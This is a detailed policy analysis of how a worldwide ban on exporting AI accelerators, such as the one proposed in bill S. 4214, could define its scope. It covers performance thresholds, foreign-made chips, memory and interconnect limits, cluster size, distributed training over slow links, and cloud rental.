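A rolling limit would need a reliable count of the working accelerators that Chinese factories produce, and a test of how well those chips train models in practice rather than on the data sheet. Independent engineers could run the test on a few hundred purchased Ascend chips. Intelligence agencies would have to make the count, and an error in it would change the limit for every buyer in the world.

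Whether a ban needs to cover chips that ordinary buyers use depends on how many chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 end up in data centres. If very few do, the ban could start at 4,800 with little loss of coverage in data centres. Nvidia and AMD have the sales records for their own chips, and Congress could ask for them before setting the threshold in law.

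## Custom accelerators and chips designed or made abroad

The limits in 3A090 apply to any chip that is fast enough, whatever its name and whoever designed it. They can therefore cover accelerators designed by some of Nvidia's largest customers, such as Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Microsoft's Maia. These companies install most of their accelerators in their own data centres. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so one bound for Ireland may never enter the United States.

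### Why a list of product names would fail

The table applies the TPP formula to the speeds that the makers advertise.

| Accelerator | Dense speed × bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU, seventh generation (Ironwood) | 4,614 × 8 | 36,912 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | about 2,520 × 8 | about 20,200 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | over 10,000 × 4 | over 40,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 | about 20,900 |
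| Cerebras WSE-3 | 12,500 × 16 | about 200,000 |

All five have a TPP at least four times the main limit of 4,800. Cerebras, an American company, makes a single chip from almost a whole silicon wafer and advertises it at 125,000 teraflops. Even if only a tenth of that is dense performance, the assumption used in the table, the chip has about 13 times the TPP of an H100, yet a ban based on the number of chips would count each as one.

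Nobody publishes a full count of accelerators by designer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's supplied much of the rest. AMD and Huawei also accounted for some of the rest, so custom accelerators probably supplied about a third of the total or a little less.

If Congress banned exports of Nvidia's and AMD's chips by name, a French laboratory that had planned to buy 10,000 Nvidia B200s could ask Google for 10,000 Ironwood TPUs, which have slightly higher peak arithmetic throughput. The laboratory would have to rework its software, and Google would have to agree to sell the hardware. Google used to keep its TPUs and rent them out, but Broadcom, which helps to design them, has taken orders worth $21 billion from the AI developer Anthropic for complete racks. With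 Nvidia's chips barred from export, Google would have a strong reason to sell abroad too.

BIS avoided this mistake even in its January 2026 rule on China, which people usually describe as being about the H200. The rule defines the chips by their performance.

A performance definition is harder to apply to custom chips because TPP depends on the speed that the maker claims. A company that neither sells nor rents out its accelerator has no reason to publish a data sheet, so a ban would need to require designers to report each chip's TPP to BIS.

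### Exporting to yourself

A company can export chips without selling them. BIS has long counted physically shipping hardware out of the United States as an export, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If Google flies TPUs from Oregon to its own data centre in Dublin, it is both the exporter and the recipient. If the TPUs go straight from Taiwan to Dublin, the shipment is legally a reexport. Google currently needs no licence for either shipment, or for one to its site in Inzai, Japan. A no-exemption ban would prohibit all three.

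The company could keep using the chips it already had in Dublin, but some would fail over time. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was interrupted 148 times by faulty GPUs and 72 times by faults in their memory over 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. Some of them presumably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent failure would be lower. Even at 9 per cent a year, a site with 50,000 accelerators and no replacements would have about 34,000 left after four years.

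Current law has an exception for servicing and replacement parts, known as RPL. The AI Diffusion Rule, as AGORA reproduces it, lists RPL among the exceptions available for advanced chips. RPL is older than the rule. It covers one-for-one replacement, so a company can't use it to swap an old accelerator for a faster one.

S. 4214 has no such exception, so an American cloud company could not send even a network card to its AI data centre in Dublin. The company could send a broken server to the United States for repair, but returning it to Dublin would be a new export. A milder ban could allow replacements if the failed chip were first returned to the United States. The data centre would then keep its capacity but fall further behind as new chips came out.

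A ban could also exempt sites that American companies own, whatever country they are in. This would not be an exemption for allies, because a Japanese-owned site would not qualify, even in Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security already distinguishes between American-owned and other sites in the five countries it added in November 2026. An exemption based on ownership makes sense if the worry is about who controls the chips, although the host government could still seize them, but not if the aim is to stop companies from moving construction abroad.

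### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule can bring such a chip under US law. The test runs as follows, with an Ironwood from TSMC as the example:

1. The product must be on the rule's list. The list includes chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090 and items of similar performance that BIS classifies elsewhere, for example because they encrypt data. An Ironwood is in 3A090.
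2. American technology must have played a part in making it. One way to meet this condition is for the chip to be the direct product of certain technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as some chip-design programs. Another is for a "major component" of the plant, meaning equipment essential to production, to be the direct product of American technology. TSMC uses etching and inspection machines from American companies, so the Ironwood qualifies even if every engineer who worked on it was Taiwanese.
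3. The supplier must know that the chip is "destined to any location worldwide", or will go into certain equipment with such a destination. Every chip that leaves the factory meets this condition.

The third step used to exclude most shipments. In 2022 it covered chips going to China, and in 2023 BIS widened it to countries to which exports then needed a licence and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, which Morrison Foerster call a major development.

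An American chip could still be controlled inside a foreign-made server. US law ignores small amounts of American content in many goods, but the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies has no such minimum, according to Morrison Foerster. It applies to American chips even after a foreign company has built them into its own machine. A worldwide ban would need the same provision, because otherwise a server maker could try to avoid the ban by adding enough expensive foreign parts to make the American share of the server's value small.

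A ban with no exceptions would hurt the United States first. An accelerator bound for Texas may start in a TSMC plant, move to another company in Taiwan for packaging and then go to Mexico for assembly into a server. US law covers all these movements before the chip reaches America. BIS has a licence exception for them, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which it also kept in November. It lets private companies outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries receive advanced chips for development, production or storage, if the supplier counts what enters and leaves each facility. A ban would need a similar exception, limited to chips that end up in the United States. Section 4 of S. 4214 contains no manufacturing exception, so Commerce would have to read the section's end-use test as covering only chips for use abroad.

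### The foundry presumption

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It may not know what it is making, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in January 2025. A customer can understate a chip's performance, and the contract may forbid the foundry to study the design file. Even with the file, its engineers may struggle to work out how fast the chip will be. A customer can also order dies that look modest on their own and have a packaging company join them into a powerful accelerator.

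BIS had previously told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. Evasion had also already occurred. In 2024, analysts who took apart a Huawei accelerator found a die from TSMC. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei, but BIS blacklisted it in January 2025.

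BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, the law presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intended it for data centres. (The nanometre figure is the name of a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) The presumption covers a phone processor as well as a TPU. A foundry or packaging company can overcome it in any of these ways:

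- **A trusted designer.** The foundry may accept the word of a designer that BIS has approved. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Cerebras. Other designers can count as "authorised" if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or in certain favoured countries, have no Chinese parent and let the foundry report on them to BIS every quarter.
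- **The foundry's own check.** The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the basic limit.
- **An approved packager's check.** One of 24 packaging companies on a BIS list confirms the transistor count instead.

Approval means only that BIS trusts a company to classify its chips honestly. Nvidia's H100 is still in 3A090.a, so a ban would still cover it. Authorised status is also temporary. According to ArentFox Schiff, a designer had to apply for full approval by April 2026 to keep the status, and would lose it 180 days after applying. BIS later moved the deadline to 31 December 2026.

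The transistor limit is a rough guide to performance. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip that got as much performance from each transistor would reach the 4,800 limit with only about 24 billion:

**80 billion × 4,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 24 billion**

A dishonest designer could design a controlled chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS presumably accepted this risk because a foundry can check its manufacturing process and a packager can check a transistor count, but neither can easily check a designer's claim about a chip's speed.

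In November 2026 BIS closed both transistor-count routes to designers in countries for which accelerators need a licence, including the five it added that month, and to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in such a country. These designers can now use only the trusted-designer route. In the South Korean newspaper article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) describes the target as Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that split an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. 이 also warns that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers could lose business, because small designers without approved status were the main users of the closed routes.

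A ban would make the presumption much harsher. A Malaysian start-up, for example, might design a 7-nanometre chip for car cameras, with 5 billion transistors. Unless BIS approves the start-up, the law now presumes that the chip is an AI accelerator, and the start-up needs a licence to bring it home from Taiwan. If a ban covered everything in 3A090.a and allowed no licences, the start-up could not bring the chip home at all. A ban should restore some way for honest designers everywhere to prove that a chip is harmless, perhaps by having an independent laboratory test a sample.

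### Accelerators that allies design

FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, designs an accelerator called RNGD for running language models, and TSMC makes it. It is a fairly modest chip. By its published figures it does 512 trillion operations a second at 8 bits on a die of 653 square millimetres:

**512 × 8 = 4,096 TPP**

**4,096 ÷ 653 mm² = 6.3**

The chip's TPP is below 4,800, but its performance density is just above 5.92, so it appears to fall in 3A090.a. Because TSMC makes it with American machines, it then comes under the foreign direct product rule. A worldwide ban on 3A090.a would prohibit a Taiwanese company from delivering a Korean-designed chip to a Korean customer, even though no American company took part in the sale.

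Moving production to Samsung would not help FuriosaAI, because Samsung's plants use American machines too. The company could avoid the ban by redesigning the chip to fall below the limits, or by finding a plant that depends on no American technology. BIS has said that making chips that exceed its 2022 limits is extremely challenging without American technology, software and tools, which suggests that no suitable plant exists.

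The argument for covering foreign-designed chips is that a narrower ban would reward foreign designers. If the ban stopped Nvidia's chips but let TSMC make the same quantity for a British or Japanese designer, foreign laboratories would lose a few years at most while the new suppliers grew. The argument against is that allies would have to give up their own products as well as American ones. Seoul is much more likely to resist that than a ban on American chips alone, and the United States needs foundries in Taiwan and South Korea to apply the rule every day.

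### Chinese chips, and where jurisdiction ends

The rule already applies to Chinese designs sent abroad for manufacture, such as files that a designer in Shenzhen sends to a foundry in Taiwan. Besides finished chips, it covers technology that a company headquartered in China develops for producing a mask, wafer or die, if the technology meets the rule's product test.

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are harder to stop because the Chinese foundry SMIC can make them in China. SMIC's plants also contain American machines, so in principle the foreign direct product rule can apply to a chip that never leaves the country. BIS used similar reasoning in May 2025. It warned that using Chinese accelerators, including specific Ascend models, risked violating US export controls, with penalties that could include imprisonment and loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS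 to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning could cover mere use because US law also forbids people to use or service an item they know was supplied illegally. BIS first wrote that the risk applied "anywhere in the world", but soon removed those words.

American officials cannot enter a data centre in Guizhou to enforce controls on Chinese chips. They have more power over a Malaysian company that buys Huawei's Ascend chips, since they can threaten to cut it off from American goods. A worldwide ban would weaken that threat, because the company would already be unable to buy American AI chips, though it would probably still want American software and other equipment. Indirect controls are more effective, because stopping a chipmaking machine at a Dutch or Japanese port is much easier than finding the chips it would have made. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions,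 and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US controls over foreign-made chipmaking machines, in order to impair China's ability to make advanced chips, and added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

The rule's reach also depends on its product list, which covers accelerators that meet the 3A090 thresholds but not every chip that a ban might name. If Congress lowered the TPP threshold or banned all hardware for large AI data centres, as S. 4214 would, some goods made in Taiwan could fall under the ban's definition and still be outside US jurisdiction. Nvidia's H20, which is below the present thresholds, might be one of them if it were shipped directly from Taiwan to the buyer. BIS would have to extend the product list to match the ban, and each extension would bring more foreign companies under US law.

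The ban might also not cover a company that makes accelerators and uses them itself. Suppose Samsung designed an accelerator, made it in South Korea and installed it in its own data centre there. The chip would be subject to the EAR, but Samsung would not have exported it, reexported it or passed it to a new user. A ban on exports, reexports and in-country transfers would therefore not apply unless BIS treated the installation as a change of end use. To stop Samsung, the United States would have to restrict the American machines, parts and servicing that Samsung's factory needs.

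## Interconnects, memory and the size of clusters

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working together, so besides the chips themselves, a ban could restrict the links between them, their memory or the size of the cluster. The United States has tried all three restrictions against China, but it dropped its limit on links after about a year.

### What the links carry

Engineers combine several ways of dividing a training run, and each puts a different load on the interconnect:

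- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the whole model and works on different text. After every step the groups average their corrections to the parameters, so each group sends and receives about as many numbers as the model has parameters.
- In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. There is less traffic, but chips stand idle when results arrive late.
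- In tensor parallelism, several chips share one matrix multiplication and combine their partial results in every layer. This needs the fastest links.

Running a trained model can also require fast links. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek ran the model on Nvidia H800s, grouping 32 GPUs in four servers to process users' prompts and 144 GPUs in 18 servers to generate the answers.

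Nvidia's machines carry this traffic over NVLink inside a server or rack, and over a slower InfiniBand or Ethernet network across the building. The table lists Nvidia's speeds per GPU in gigabytes per second, with both directions added together.

| System | GPUs joined by NVLink | NVLink | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 2022 | 8 | 900 | 100 |
| GB300 rack, 2025 | 72 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Vera Rubin rack, 2026 | 72 | 3,600 | 400 |

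NVLink is nine times as fast as the network in all three. Both have quadrupled in speed since 2022, and the number of GPUs that NVLink connects has risen ninefold, so engineers can now use tensor parallelism across a whole rack.

### The 600-gigabyte test

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled a chip only if it had a processing score of 4,800 or more and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with chips other than memory. The government singled out fast links because they make chips suitable for networking in data centres and supercomputers, as Fortune (2023) explains. The test also left out gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which scored about 5,300 but lacked NVLink, the company's fast chip-to-chip link.

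Nvidia warned in August 2022 that $400 million of quarterly sales to China were at risk. It responded with the A800, an A100 with its chip-to-chip speed cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The export rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to go faster, but Nvidia told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune, that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the government's limit.

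The H800 did the same for the H100, with NVLink running at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The rule counted every input and output, so the PCIe connection added 128, for a total of 528. Nvidia also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, but left the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds unchanged. The H800's processing score was therefore more than three times the rule's processing threshold, but the chip was still legal to sell to China.

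*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how DeepSeek worked around the slower NVLink connections. The company avoided tensor parallelism during training and used a form of pipeline parallelism in which the chips calculate while data is in transit. It also fitted each eight-GPU server with eight network cards, each carrying 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second in each direction. These cards are also standard in H100 servers, but they mattered more when NVLink was slow.

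The slower links required extra engineering effort from DeepSeek, but it still trained a strong model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit above which their draft agreement would prohibit training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in October 2023 that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth from the test for whether a chip is controlled. (BIS wrote in one of the rule's replies to public comments that it had kept bandwidth in the test, but the new limits don't include it.) The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) confirmed that the new rules covered the A800 and H800.

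Interconnects still matter to a lesser extent. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that a socket for high-bandwidth connections is evidence that a chip was designed for data centres. That evidence can decide whether the lower thresholds in 3A090 apply.

### Why "both" fails and "either" catches too much

When a ban covers only chips that meet two conditions, a chipmaker can escape it by failing one of them, and will pick the one that matters less to its customers. Nvidia slowed the links between chips because buyers could partly make up for that with software, while a cut in arithmetic speed would have meant buying more chips.

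Banning any chip that meets either condition would close that gap. The table compares six chips with the 2022 limits. The transfer rates include PCIe where the chip has it.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Ban needs both | Ban needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 | Banned | Banned |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 | Allowed | Banned |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 | Banned | Banned |
| H800 | 15,832 | 528 | Allowed | Banned |
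| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 | Allowed | Banned |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6, for network switches | Negligible | 25,600 | Allowed | Banned |

The "either" test catches the H20, which the present thresholds do not cover. But it also catches the Tomahawk 6, a network switch chip that does no AI arithmetic and could be carrying a bank's payments. The 2022 rule used an "either" test in its lower category, 3A991.p, where a transfer rate of 150 gigabytes a second was enough whatever the chip's arithmetic speed. That did little harm because few destinations needed a licence, but under a worldwide ban the same test would block exports to every country.

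A better design would ban chips with fast arithmetic regardless of their interconnect speed, as BIS has done since 2023. It could then use an interconnect speed test to catch chips with moderate arithmetic performance, such as the H20. Applying that test only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 would exclude switch chips.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added HBM to the control list as 3A090.c because Chinese accelerators depended on imported HBM.

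The limit is a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre:

**Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack**

A typical HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of 7.4 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS chose a density limit, as it did for processor performance, so that designers could not get around it by buying more of a smaller product. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. The GDDR7 memory in gaming cards reaches about 0.7.

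Sellers need a licence to ship HBM to Macau, to the countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies based in any of them. BIS presumes denial for most such buyers. A licence exception covers stacks with a density below 3.3, on strict terms:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a favoured country, and no Chinese parent.
- The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant.
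- If more than 1 per cent of the stacks are missing from the finished chips, the seller must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more, or report it to BIS within 60 days if it can't.

The HBM control applies only to memory sold on its own. Once the memory is packaged with a processor, export controls apply to the finished chip based on its processing score and performance density. To prevent evasion by attaching a token logic chip, BIS still counts memory as HBM if it is joined only to a memory controller. But the HBM control doesn't cover memory packaged with a real processor, even one with modest computing performance, so an H20 can contain 96 gigabytes of HBM and be outside 3A090. A ban that restricted HBM but set no memory limit for finished chips would have the same gap.

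A worldwide ban on HBM would stop foreign companies from making accelerators sooner than a ban on the finished chips would, and it would affect few other buyers. Without an exception, it would also stop Nvidia's production, because South Korean companies make most of the HBM that TSMC packages with Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. The counting rule in the present licence exception is a reasonable model for one. A packaging plant could receive HBM only if nearly all of it went into finished chips sent to the United States.

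### Four ways to measure a cluster

The limits on clusters discussed here use several units that are hard to compare. The oldest is the definition of a supercomputer that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in 2022 to restrict sales for supercomputers in China. It covers a system with at least 100 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 teraflops) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume fits 400 racks, each taking up four feet by four feet of floor.

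The definition suits weather and weapons simulations better than AI. An H100 does 67 teraflops at 64 bits, so the limit takes about 1,500 of them:

**100,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 1,493**

Nvidia's B300 does little more than one teraflop at 64 bits, because Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit hardware to make room for 4-bit units. A cluster of B300s therefore reaches the limit through its 32-bit speed, which is about 80 teraflops per chip, so it takes 2,500 chips. Together they have a TPP of 150 million, more than six times that of the 1,493 H100s. As chips have improved at AI, a definition meant to catch powerful machines has come to allow clusters more AI performance before it covers them.

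Aggregate TPP avoids this problem. The November 2026 rule sets its limit at 12 million, which works out as follows:

**H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips, or 95 servers of eight**

**B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips**

**GB300 rack: 72 × 60,000 = 4,320,000, so 12,000,000 ÷ 4,320,000 = 2.8 racks**

Three of Nvidia's 2025 racks together exceed the limit. A single Vera Rubin rack, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, would exceed it only if BIS accepts the higher of two advertised speeds as a dense speed. Nvidia lists each GPU's 4-bit speed as 35,000 teraflops for training and 50,000 for running models. The higher figure relies on compressing data inside the chip. The rack's TPP is 10.1 million at the lower speed and 14.4 million at the higher one.

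Electrical power is easier to check from outside, because a power company knows how much it supplies. S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill, uses a limit of 20 megawatts as part of one test for an AI data centre. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 20 megawatts can run about 15,700 H100s before cooling. A GB300 rack draws about 140 kilowatts, so the same supply can run about 10,300 B300s, which have two and a half times the combined TPP of those H100s. A power limit therefore has to fall as chips become more efficient.

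The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The unit is easy to picture, but the rule has to specify the numerical precision at which chips are compared. Up to six B300s fit within the limit if the comparison uses 16-bit speed, but only four fit if it uses TPP.

| Measure | Limit | In H100s | In B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 4 to 6 |
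| November 2026 rule | 12 million aggregate TPP | 758 | 200 |
| 2022 supercomputer definition | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 | 1,493 | 2,500 |
| S. 4214 | 20 megawatts | 15,700 | 10,300 |

Measured in H100s, the highest limit is almost a thousand times the lowest, mostly because their drafters had different aims. Scher and colleagues wanted to catch a secret training run, while the November limit concerns how much computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies. Aggregate TPP is probably the best unit for a ban, since BIS already uses it and a seller can calculate it from an invoice. Electrical power would still be a useful check on owners who understate what they have.

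### Switches and optical links

A cluster also needs switches, which direct traffic between servers, and optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light for the longer cables. US controls on AI chips mostly do not cover this equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router or switch under 4A090 even if it met the performance limits. S. 4214 would cover networking equipment for AI data centres.

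The main reason to include switches is that a ban on new accelerators leaves the old ones abroad. Suppose a French company has 2,048 H100s scattered over several small installations. It can join them into one cluster in a single building with 96 ordinary switches of 64 ports each:

**64 switches × 32 GPUs = 2,048 GPUs, plus 32 switches to join the 64**

A ban that covered switches could prevent this, but enforcers would have to notice an order for 96 switches, which any bank or university might place. Foreign suppliers could also fill the order. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of its Ascend 910C accelerators into one machine using the company's own network. Their combined TPP is 4.6 million, slightly more than a GB300 rack's, although each Ascend chip is far weaker than a B300.

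Ethernet switches and optical transceivers carry web pages, phone calls and payments, so banning them would damage every data centre abroad. NVLink switches connect only Nvidia's GPUs and chips designed to work with them, so banning them would hurt hardly anyone outside AI. It would also achieve less, since most NVLink switches ship inside servers or racks that the chip ban would cover anyway. A sensible ban would include NVLink switches and similar products sold as spare parts, and would restrict ordinary network equipment only when the seller knows it is for a large AI cluster.

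### Training across distant sites

Cluster limits are based on the assumption that chips have to be close together to train one model. Google weakened that assumption in 2023 by training its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, although it had a very fast private network. Since then, researchers have worked on training over slow links.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. In ordinary data parallelism, the groups exchange corrections after every step. With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, say 100, and then sends the others only the total change in its parameters. The sites average the changes, update the shared model and start again. In this example, they make 100 times fewer exchanges. The copies diverge between exchanges, and averaging them reduces the model's quality. *Can Model Merging Improve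 Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as a drawback of the method, though it also cites work in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduced a newer version of DiLoCo, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises tests of it. In the largest result here, sites in four US regions jointly trained a model with 12 billion parameters over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, using 1/236 of the bandwidth that ordinary training needs. The model matched one trained in a single data centre on standard language tests. Sites could use different generations of GPU, and a site that failed lost only its own latest round of work.

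Twelve billion corrections at 16 bits each total 192 gigabits, which take 38 seconds to send at 5 gigabits a second. A training step usually takes a few seconds, so sending the corrections after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. Sending them only every 100 steps would leave plenty of time for the transfer.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) proposes reducing the waiting further by letting sites stay only roughly in agreement, so that part of the exchange can happen while the chips keep training. In the reported experiments, the chips spent much more of their time working, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo.

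Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites connected by long-distance optical fibre. On a small test problem, 5 bits per number were enough instead of 16, which tripled the rate at which sites could send updates. Over 1,000 kilometres, one wavelength of light in a fibre could carry 158 billion of these numbers a second. At that rate, an update for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would take about four seconds:

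**671 billion ÷ 158 billion a second = 4.2 seconds**

A fibre can carry dozens of wavelengths, so link speed is unlikely to stop a well-funded developer. Occasional interruptions wouldn't stop one either, since missing 2 per cent of the exchanges raised the final error by only about 0.8 per cent, within the margin of uncertainty. But the test problem had just 22,000 parameters. Reddy also ran only the early stages of training a 70-million-parameter language model from scratch, and briefly fine-tuned others with up to a billion parameters. How precise the updates must be late in a large training run is still unknown.

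DeepSeek-V3 has 56 times as many parameters as the 12-billion-parameter model, so these experiments do not show that slow links would suffice for the largest models. But they make it risky to define a cluster by its building or the speed of its links. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats separate groups of chips as one cluster when their links exceed 25 gigabits a second, but at that speed, sending each of DeepSeek-V3's updates at 5 bits per number would take only 134 seconds. The draft's other test, whether the groups work on the same task, is more reliable, although inspectors would have to find out what the groups were doing.

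Sixty-four hidden groups of 16 H100s would cost about $32 million at the draft's 2025 prices. Each group is small enough to avoid registration if it works alone. One group would need two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations, but all 64 cooperating perfectly would need less than twelve days. Efficiency losses from DiLoCo would make this take longer, perhaps much longer with so many groups, but probably not two years.

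Memory is a stronger obstacle to such a scheme. In DiLoCo's usual form every site holds a full copy of the model, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter:

**16 H100s × 80 GB = 1,280 GB, enough for about 80 billion parameters**

**DeepSeek-V3: 671 billion × 16 bytes = 10,736 GB, or 135 H100s**

A limit of 16 H100s therefore also restricts the size of the model that each group can train, while the November rule's 758 H100s can hold 3.8 trillion parameters. Developers can save memory by storing numbers less precisely or by splitting the model across sites, though this slows training somewhat. Even so, a ban that relies on small clusters being harmless should limit their total memory as well as their TPP.

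The method also gives allies a way round an export ban. A company in France and one in Japan could train a model together on the accelerators they already own, without shipping any chips. Only parameter updates would cross the border, and BIS removed its control on model weights in November 2026. A test based on common ownership, like the one in S. 4214, would not treat the two companies' sites as one. The Morrison Foerster guide describes a broader test in the November rule. That test counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole, but it is uncertain whether two companies that exchange an update every few minutes would meet it.

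DiLoCo is less useful on scattered gaming cards, because each card would have to hold a full copy of the model. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of only about two billion parameters. A ban could exempt cards in home computers with little risk that they would be used this way to train large models, as long as it still covered servers that hold many cards.

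## Whether renting computing power counts as an export

A developer that can't buy accelerators can rent them from a company that can. It sends its program and data over a network to the owner's data centre, where the chips run the program and return the results. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, an article on a bill before Congress, gives two examples. INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs through an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, a large Chinese internet company, obtained 15,000 Blackwell chips through contracts worth $1.2 billion with Datasection, a Japanese provider. If either company had tried to import Nvidia's B200, BIS would have reviewed the licence application with a presumption of denial.

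The practice was widespread well before that. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* describes ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, as having "unfettered access" to GPUs abroad through cloud companies. A ban on exporting chips to France or Japan would have the same weakness if developers there could rent the chips they were no longer allowed to buy.

### Why BIS treated rental as a service

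Export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology. A cloud company that rents out a chip moves none of these, because the chip stays in its rack and the customer receives only the result of its own calculation. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly took the view that a foreigner could use a program hosted on an American server without causing an export, as long as the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

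A developer training an AI model gets most of the benefit of buying chips by renting them, because it needs them for only a few months and keeps the model afterwards. The US government still has one reason to prefer rental, since the chips' owner can cut off a customer in seconds but nobody can recall a server already shipped to China.

National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* recalls a public comment warning BIS that the 2022 chip controls might let China rent the equivalent of the supercomputers it could not buy. The article concluded in 2025 that no US export control would restrict cloud rental once BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. That conclusion was slightly too broad, because BIS had warned in May 2025 that a chip seller might need a licence if it knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.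 Ordinary commercial training remained outside the controls.

### Proposals aimed at the customer

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer, including the people who ultimately owned the account. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could have barred particular customers or whole countries. The proposal relied on emergency powers over malicious cyber activity, so Commerce did not have to classify renting computing power as an export. The department had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

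The Remote Access Security Act would take the more direct route of amending the 2018 export control law so that BIS could require licences for certain kinds of remote access, as it does for exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. That month BIS also made it easier to sell H200s to China, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the two developments as mixed signals about US aims.

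The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it as pending on 4 December. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027. The annual defence bill could be used to pass export controls. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks wants the Senate to pass the export-control measures in the defence bill without delay. Banks named his own "SI Overwatch" bill and referred to legislation by three other senators, but the report does not mention the Remote Access Security Act.

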